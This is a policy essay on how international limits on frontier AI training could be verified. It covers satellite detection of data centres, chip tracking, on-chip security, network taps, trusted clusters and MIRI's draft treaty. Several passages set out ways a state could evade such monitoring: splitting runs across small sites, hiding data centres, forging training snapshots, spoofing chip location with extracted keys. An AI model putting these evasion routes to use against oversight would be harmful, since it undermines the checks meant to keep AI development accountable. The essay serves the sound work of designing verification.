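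On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage of China is much thinner. According to Globaia's *The Build-out*, only three of the 86 sites then in the catalogue were Chinese. Yet a research institute linked to the Chinese government, cited in Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025), had counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. An intelligence agency with its own satellites should do better than a research group that buys images, but there is no public evidence of how much better.

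How visible a data centre is from outside depends mostly on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably pick out data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A building for that many chips may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers of a kind usually found on much larger buildings. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on one small test, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. If the figure is roughly right, a training run of 10²⁷ operations at a single site would be hard to miss, but one of 10²⁵ could easily go unnoticed.

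Nobody was trying to hide the data centres in that test. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100s would be difficult but can't rule it out. Data centres can also be hard to recognise when nobody has deliberately disguised them. Huawei's largest, in Guizhou, resembles a European town with a clock tower, and Taipei Times (2026) reports that a permanent low hum is a clue to what it is. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

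A state could also try to hide a data center on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that powering and cooling 100,000 H100 chips there would be manageable, and that satellites would probably not detect the heat. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Other countries could also track the ships that lay undersea power cables, since there are perhaps 20 or 30 such ships. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site, or one disguised as a factory, more likely than an underwater one.

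### Electricity

To deliver 450 megawatts to a new customer, a utility must build substations and power lines, which satellites can photograph. The utility's records would reveal more, but a foreign government has no right to them. Even with the records, it couldn't tell from a steady load of 10 megawatts that a customer was an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also use power around the clock, as do the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the American government has identified.

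A developer can generate its own electricity too. Regulators had offered xAI permits for only 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Local opponents could fly over the site, but foreign governments would usually have to rely on satellites. A determined state might use nuclear power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

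### Chip production and sales

Small data centres are easy to hide, so Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead. Chip factories are harder for a state to hide, and fewer than 20 of them make the advanced chips that AI needs. Only three companies make the fast memory used with those chips.

Sales records can already reveal who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the company that owned them. They expect that further work would reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million. That is a small share of the total, but three times as many as the 10²⁷ run needs. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are, and a company can move them after buying them.

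This kind of monitoring favours the United States. Washington can require Nvidia, an American company, to report its customers. Beijing can read what American companies tell their investors, but it can't demand Nvidia's order book. Washington's advantage would shrink if China made more of its own chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

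China therefore can't match the whole American industry for some years, but a single forbidden training run requires much less. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. For now, legal imports matter more than domestic chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million American H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028. Once the chips are delivered, the seller's records are a poor guide to where they are.

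### Papers, job advertisements and spies

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he guessed that the work had become secret. A similar silence would reveal less today, because the leading AI companies already keep most details of their training secret. Google did not report how many chips it used for one of its early Gemini models, and outside estimates ranged from about 49,000 to 78,000.

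Job advertisements are slightly more useful. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining them with building permits, requests for grid connections and data on water use to detect hidden construction or training. ("AML" stands for anti-money-laundering, in which banks look for suspicious patterns in a similar way.) Much of the data it lists comes from American public databases, and China publishes less. A company that only served existing models to customers would hire many of the same engineers as one secretly training a new model.

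Spies and informants can learn what AI chips are being used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count national intelligence among six main ways to verify a deal, because it may not need the other side's consent. They treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements. But they say it is unclear how effective intelligence work is, and that third parties struggle to check its findings.

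Large projects give a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit. About 3,000 people were working at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in July 2025. If one person in a thousand would tell a foreign government about a secret, a project with 3,000 people has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such person, and a project with 200 has an 18 percent chance. Builders can reveal that a data centre exists, but the number of people who know the size of a particular training run may be closer to 200.

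Intercepting a data centre's communications reveals little, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The heavy traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site, and the operator can cut the training network off from the internet. Vibration sensors might confirm a suspicion about an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Hackers who broke into the developer's systems could read the training records directly. A government that used those records to accuse a rival would have to decide how much to reveal about how it got them.

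### What the chips are doing

The chips that train a model can also answer its users' questions. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 could complete the 10²⁷ run in about 25 days, or in 90 days using 28 percent of its chips while the rest served customers. Satellite images would show the same fans running in either case. Outsiders often don't even know which company is renting the chips.

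This makes a cap on training runs a poor choice for a deal without inspectors. Outsiders have some chance of checking a cap on chips or on the size of sites.

| What the treaty caps | Signs visible from outside | Easiest way to cheat | How well outsiders could police it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Almost none, short of spying | Train in a legal data centre | Very poorly |
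| Chips in each country | Factory output, sales, shipments | Smuggle or hide chips | Roughly, with perhaps a million chips missing worldwide |
| Power of each site | Buildings, cooling, substations | Use many small sites | Well above 100 MW, poorly below 10 MW |

The caps that outsiders can police would also restrict much more than large training runs. Since 79,000 H100s could finish the 10²⁷ FLOP training run in a year, a chip cap low enough to prevent it would have to leave each country with less computing power than Huawei has at Horinger. Most existing AI services would have to shut down, and neither Washington nor Beijing would agree to that.

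A freeze on new large sites would be easier to accept because it would leave existing services running. It would still demand real restraint, since the record capacity of the biggest data centres has been doubling every seven months, or growing roughly elevenfold every two years. But companies could still put better chips in existing buildings. Epoch AI projects that computing capacity at Google's Omaha site will rise four and a half times by 2028, while its electrical power rises by only two-thirds. A limit set in megawatts would therefore have to fall every year to hold computing capacity steady.

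### How a large run becomes a small one

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. They also note that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year as they did the year before. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 90 days to train and initially needs 10²⁷ operations.

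| Years from now | Operations needed | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with improving chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 MW | 450 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 107,000 | 150 MW | 94 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 36,000 | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 12,000 | 17 MW | 4 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 | 5.6 MW | 0.9 MW |

After four years, training the same model takes one eighty-first of the operations. The data centre needed to train it draws less than 10 megawatts after about three and a half years with H100s, or two and a half with improving chips. AI systems already do some of the research behind these gains. If they doubled the pace of that research, so that the operations needed fell ninefold each year, the data centre's power would drop below 10 megawatts in about 17 months.

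How much this matters depends on why the governments wanted a limit. If they feared falling behind each other, a secret copy of a four-year-old model might not worry them, because the same methods would have improved everyone's legal models too. If they feared that a model of a certain ability could help someone make a biological weapon, that model would be just as dangerous in a small building.

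If governments lowered the limit on training compute every year, they would soon be banning runs too small for anyone to detect. Scher and colleagues propose banning runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-R1 took. A developer could exceed that limit in 90 days with about 320 H100 chips, using less than half a megawatt. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods and enforce the restriction through interviews and whistleblowers. Rival governments could not monitor this research by satellite because it leaves so little to photograph.

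A developer could also divide a run among many sites. Companies usually put the chips for a run together because they exchange updates constantly over very fast links. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer and send less data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes one from Google DeepMind that needs about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Split among 64 sites, the 10²⁷ run would need 5,000 H100s and 7 megawatts at each, small enough for satellites to miss. Epoch AI expected in late 2025 that training at a single site would remain the norm for two years, but that forecast is about companies with no reason to conceal their training. Scher and Thiergart think a state breaking a treaty would be willing to pay, say, 30 percent more to split a run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers may arrange their hardware to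 escape registration and monitoring.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* replies that a secret run of this kind would need tens of thousands of separate clusters, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would reveal it. That number depends on MIRI's proposed treaty, which would allow no more than 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. Under that limit, the 10²⁷ run would need 20,000 clusters. Without the limit and inspectors to enforce it, the run would need only 64 clusters.

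Some gains leave no visible sign. After the main training run, developers improve a model by training it further on selected problems or finding better ways to prompt it. Scher and colleagues set a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations for this later training. Thirty-two H100 chips could reach that ceiling in 90 days.

### Training limits that could hold without inspectors

A ceiling on training runs fails as a closed deal for much the same reasons as a ban on autonomous modes in drones. A party that cheats can finish a prohibited run in under a month, in a building that everyone knows about, and probably only a spy would catch it.

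A freeze on new sites above about 100 megawatts is more likely to hold. A large data centre usually takes around two years to build. If each period in Coe and Vaynman's model is three months, the builder has about a one-in-eight chance of finishing in any period. With the other numbers from the earlier illustration, the watcher then needs only a 31 percent chance per period of noticing the work. Satellites should have a much better chance than that of detecting a site above ground. The freeze is weakest against rushed projects. xAI reportedly built the first Colossus in 122 days, and a rival would have to notice such a site and respond within weeks.

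China might well refuse a freeze anyway. Its largest sites are so far behind Colossus 2 that freezing now would preserve the American lead, as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have. A common ceiling somewhat above today's largest American site would let China catch up, and outsiders could police it equally well, but it wouldn't restrain anyone for the first year or so.

On current trends, either limit could restrain the most dangerous training for two or three years. By then, a model that takes 450 megawatts to train today could be trained in a building that satellites would miss. A state willing to split its training runs among small sites could get around the limit sooner. Both governments might keep obeying the limit for years after it stopped restraining such training, because neither would need a giant data centre to train the models the other had feared.

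## What inspection of AI training would add and reveal

Inspectors inside a data centre, or devices attached to its chips, could detect whether the chips were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. But the developer would have to let the inspectors or devices in, and they would be close to some of the most valuable secrets that companies and governments have.

### Checking one training run

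Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a developer plans one of 8 × 10²⁶, which would use about 260,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency to describe how another state could check such a run.

The developer would make two declarations. One would list its chips and their locations. The other would cover what the chips did, and would include the training code, the data, the finished model and snapshots of the model from different points in the run. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions:

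1. Did the run happen as the developer declared?
2. Did it obey the treaty's rules?
3. Did the declared chips do any other large job?
4. Does anyone in the country have large numbers of undeclared chips?

A cheat has to evade only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors would catch 99 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centres, a cheat would hide a data centre.

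Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions. The layer that gives the most complete view of what a chip has done uses security features inside the AI chips. A chip with "secure boot" starts only if its basic software is an approved version. That software could record every job and sign the record with a secret key, producing a certificate that particular code and data were used to produce a particular model.

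Inspection is difficult because the suspected cheat owns the chip and may have designed it. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

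Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate from the chips. A tap copies a random sample of the traffic between chips, and analysts compare it with what the declared job should have produced. They could notice a secret second run because its traffic would not match the declared job. But the most revealing traffic passes between chips inside the same server, where fitting a tap would require redesigning the hardware. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the developer shares the key.

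Another layer combines sensors with spot checks. An inspector can start from one snapshot, repeat the training up to the next one with the declared code and data, and check whether the results roughly match. With hourly snapshots, a 90-day run has 2,160 such stretches. If the developer faked 5 percent of them, repeating 60 at random would expose at least one fake about 95 percent of the time, using less than 3 percent as much computation as the full run. A clever developer might still be able to forge snapshots that pass, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to detect them.

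Spot checks show that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. To detect other work, inspectors could compare the power the chips used with the power the declared work should have needed. This comparison would be approximate, and at SpaceX's Colossus 2, an error of 5 percent could hide the work of about 60,000 H100s. Those chips would need 16 months to finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but only 12 hours to finish one of 10²⁴.

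The remaining layers depend on people. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see parts of their employer's declarations, meet inspectors regularly in private and earn a reward for exposing a lie. Inspectors could also interview staff who had not come forward and look for inconsistencies. National intelligence agencies would keep spying.

Many people know something about a normal training run. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project would probably employ fewer, and its government could pick loyal people and watch them closely. Training runs will also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering.

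| Layer | What it observes | Cheating it could catch | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code, data and models on each chip | False declarations, secret jobs on known chips | Years of work, possibly new chips |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips | The same | Designs exist, and equipment may take about two years |
| Sensors and spot checks | Power use, repeated stretches of training | The same, if the job is large | Simple sensors, unfinished methods of analysis |
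| Whistleblowers | What employees choose to report | Any kind, including hidden sites | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees | Any kind | Could start soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Stolen documents, informants, intercepted messages | Any kind | Already at work |

The two-year figure is rough. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor in a tamper-proof case beside the AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They thought most other methods would need years of research. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* presented only a schematic design for a related device, which would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster.

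Limited funding may partly explain the slow progress. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for such devices in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s. Production would also take time, because precise checks might need a device on every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

Governments could start without the devices if they accepted more intrusive visits. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This would establish where the chips were but reveal little about what they were computing.

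### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI published in 2025, relies on this kind of access. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone could carry out a smaller run.

Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep together outside a monitored facility, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about five years to reach the upper threshold but only 18 days to reach the lower one. The limit on chips would therefore prevent someone with a single small cluster from breaking the ban, but not from doing a medium-sized run without approval.

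The treaty's members would also have to find the chips that companies already own, using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, informants and inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. At first inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Better security features might later allow fewer visits and a wider range of permitted work.

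Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved training methods. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had broken the draft's ban on research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such a ban, some to uncover secret projects and others to watch known laboratories. Still, the ban is probably the least enforceable part of the plan, because an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

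Several features of the draft resemble those of older treaties. Its inspections of suspicious sites have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Both agreements have an Executive Council, but the convention's has 41 members and MIRI's would start with two, the United States and China. The draft also protects each government's own intelligence gathering, as SALT I protected satellites. Its permanent monitoring of civilian sites most resembles that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses cameras, seals and regular visits to keep track of nuclear material.

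Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets, and perhaps last for decades. They also acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept it. Koopmanschap and Barten find that proposals of this kind do not establish how small a violation can get before verification and enforcement stop being feasible. MIRI would restrict research to slow the rate at which violations get smaller, so its chip rules depend on the research ban.

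### What inspectors could learn

An honest declaration would contain almost everything a rival company would want to steal. A thief with the parameters of a finished model could run the model without paying to train it. The code and data would show how to build the next one.

Even without seeing the model, inspectors could learn from a series of chip records how often a laboratory ran experiments and when it was preparing something large. Breakdowns would show how reliable its equipment was. Records from across a whole country would show how much computing power the government could mobilise in a crisis and which shortages would limit it.

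Military work is the hardest problem. A cluster that trains a commercial model may also serve an intelligence agency or a weapons programme. If the treaty exempted military data centres, a state could do a forbidden training run in one. If it covered them, foreign inspectors would examine the computers that a rival's armed forces would use in a war.

The monitoring equipment could be dangerous, since a tap that copies traffic might also transmit it, or shut down the cluster on command. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple open design, identical in every country, that both sides help to vet. Each side would take apart a random sample of the devices to check that nobody had added anything. They worry less about lists of data centres, although an enemy could use them to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear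 bases were.

### Proving compliance without opening the files

The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory measured one part of a missile and recorded little else. Several proposals for AI would similarly let an inspector test the evidence without taking it away.

One is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting state supplies and secures the machines, so it can be confident that they run the test correctly. The inspected state controls the room around them, blocking radio signals, watching the cables and searching everyone who leaves. The machines take in the developer's files and output a brief result, possibly only "pass" or "fail".

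A thief could learn very little from a result that short. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits. If one bit left the room each day, copying the model would take more than 40 billion years.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret, however, such as whether a cluster is doing military work. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on the exact questions and on how often inspectors could ask them. A fixed list of questions would also make it easier to prepare a deception. Human auditors could investigate odd results, but would learn more in the process. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this, because the parties could wipe the AI's memory afterwards. Both governments would first have to trust the same AI.

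"Confidential computing" is meant to replace the guarded room with protections inside a single chip. It keeps the model and the test questions encrypted and lets only an approved program combine them. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing the model. The partners in that pilot were willing, but a government determined to cheat could attack the hardware, and current chips would probably not withstand the attack.

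Cryptographers also have "zero-knowledge proofs", which show that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer could in principle prove that a particular model came from a training run below the limit without disclosing anything else about it. But generating such a proof takes far more computation than the run itself, which makes it impractical for frontier training today. The proof also would not rule out a second run on other chips.

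Some designs do not require inspectors to see the files. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry text to users but not the updates that a large training run needs to exchange. Inspectors would have to check the cables but not the code. This limit would restrict honest developers too, so it suits data centres used only to answer users' questions. Links would have to be even slower to prevent training with newer methods that exchange less data.

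The time a chip takes to answer a signal could also show roughly where it is. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres from the sender. This works only if the chip's key stays secret, because an owner who extracted the key could use it to have another machine answer from the expected location.

All these methods concern chips that inspectors already know about. To find the others, they would still need sales records, informants or spies.

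### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues in War on the Rocks that better monitoring may not bring a deal closer. He gives three warnings from the history of arms control.

His first is the familiar trade-off between proving compliance and exposing secrets. The second is that AI makes each piece of information more revealing. An analyst with a powerful model could combine a seemingly harmless list of chip failures with satellite images, job advertisements and shipping records to work out when a laboratory would finish its next system. The inspected state also has to consider what its rival might learn by applying future models to records it has kept.

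The third warning is that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. During the test-ban debates, scientists showed that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would weaken the shock that reached distant seismographs. Opponents of a ban assumed that digging and concealing such a cavity would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. The effect was real, but the science alone did not justify either side's standard for verification. Daley expects similar arguments over how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how quickly.

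He thinks these problems reinforce one another. A state that fears spying releases less data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the deal then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may recover some of the lost certainty, but it also lets the rival infer more from the data it receives.

This argument depends on assurance and exposure increasing together, which pass-or-fail designs aim to prevent. Engineers could make the test inside a trusted cluster much better at catching forgeries, and it would still release only one bit. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal is always possible if inspectors can see everything relevant and nothing else, so each step in that direction should make agreement easier. Rivals will also use better AI to analyse satellite images and shipping records whether or not they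 sign a treaty, so a government deciding on one should count only what it would add to what rivals could learn anyway.

Daley accepts part of this. He wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning the inspected state can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this works for a whole treaty against a hostile government.

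A pass-or-fail answer also does little to address his third warning, and might make that problem worse. A senator who distrusts the treaty would have to accept a "pass" without seeing the evidence. After a "fail", the accusing government would have no evidence to show its allies, who have doubted more detailed accusations. The parties could agree to release more information after a failed test, but the accused state would have a strong reason to refuse.

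Daley convincingly warns against expecting engineers to produce an agreement, but the prediction that better tools will do harm is weaker, because the X-ray scanner helped Washington and Moscow finish the INF Treaty once both wanted it.

### Verification first, agreement first, or warnings

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) described the aim as being able to confirm that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the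 same rules at the same time.

The main argument for building verification first is that it takes time. A government that suddenly wanted a limit, perhaps after a disaster, would have to choose from whatever methods were ready. Developing the equipment now costs little and commits nobody to a treaty. If engineers started at the end of 2026 and met the two-year estimate, they would finish around the end of 2028. By then, on current trends, a secret training run would need about a ninth as many chips as it would today.

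The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, also recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures. It wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on verification technology. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* shows that the same programme includes extending the American lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. Chinese officials might reasonably ask whether the verification work was meant to support a limit or to extend that lead.

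amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* cites two precedents, Project Vela, an American programme begun in 1959 to develop ways of detecting nuclear tests, and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Project Vela supports the argument well, because its work preceded the 1963 test ban treaty. The 1988 experiment supports it less well, because the American and Soviet scientists who measured explosions at each other's test sites were improving the verification of a treaty their governments had already signed in 1974. That treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, did not take effect until 1990, with new rules for checking it.

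Verification can also be ready without an agreement taking effect. Scientists spent two decades preparing a system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its roughly 300 monitoring stations have detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, but the treaty has never entered into force.

Those who would agree to limits before working out verification can argue that governments lack the will more than the technology. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors with enough access can often do without advanced devices. An agreement would also create demand for better devices, because chipmakers have little reason to redesign their products for inspection before there are any inspectors. Each year without a limit adds more chips for inspectors to find. MIRI's draft is close to this position, though its verification would not come much later than the agreement. Governments would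 begin with transparency measures and add stricter limits as support grew. Inspectors would at first do by hand what devices might do later.

The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed in 1972, still has no inspectorate, which shows the danger of agreeing to limits before arranging inspections. Delayed verification was tolerable for the 1974 limit on nuclear tests because a bomb slightly above 150 kilotons would not have changed the balance between the superpowers. If one forbidden training run could change the balance between rivals, a state would take a much greater risk by complying before it could check the other side.

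Daley proposes a more modest bargain in which states would warn each other about large training runs but not limit them. In his example, the United States and China would each have to declare any run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. Both could continue developing AI, and neither would have to prepare for the worst because of a rumour. This could appeal to governments that reject any limit on training. Daley admits that a country expecting a decisive and lasting advantage would have no reason to warn its rival.

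Warnings reduce what a state gives up, but they still need verification, since a state that wanted to surprise its rival would not declare a training run. They also have to arrive early, because the other side can do little if inspectors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Incident notices, such as those the United States and China agreed to exchange in September 2026, are easier because each government reports on itself, but a government can leave out anything embarrassing.

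In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that, as a first step, every frontier developer give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it at once. Under his proposal, companies in democracies would then coordinate their pace of development, and their governments would seek whatever agreement with China they could verify.

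In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation and again rejected a general pause. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would prefer to block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap computing power. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except in safety work.

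These rules fit the danger better than a count of operations, since a small run can produce a dangerous model, but they are harder for another country to check. A satellite can't measure a model's abilities or show whether a laboratory is using it for research. Embedded evaluators could do both, and could also confirm that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Amodei said it had. But Beijing has little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company, and Amodei does not propose to give Chinese evaluators the same access.

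Some critics in Congress want to go further and legislate a ban straight away. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. An American ban would not need China's consent, but it would not stop Chinese companies. American inspectors enforcing it could still test taps, sensors and spot checks in working data centres, and learn how much those methods reveal, before anyone asked a rival to accept them.
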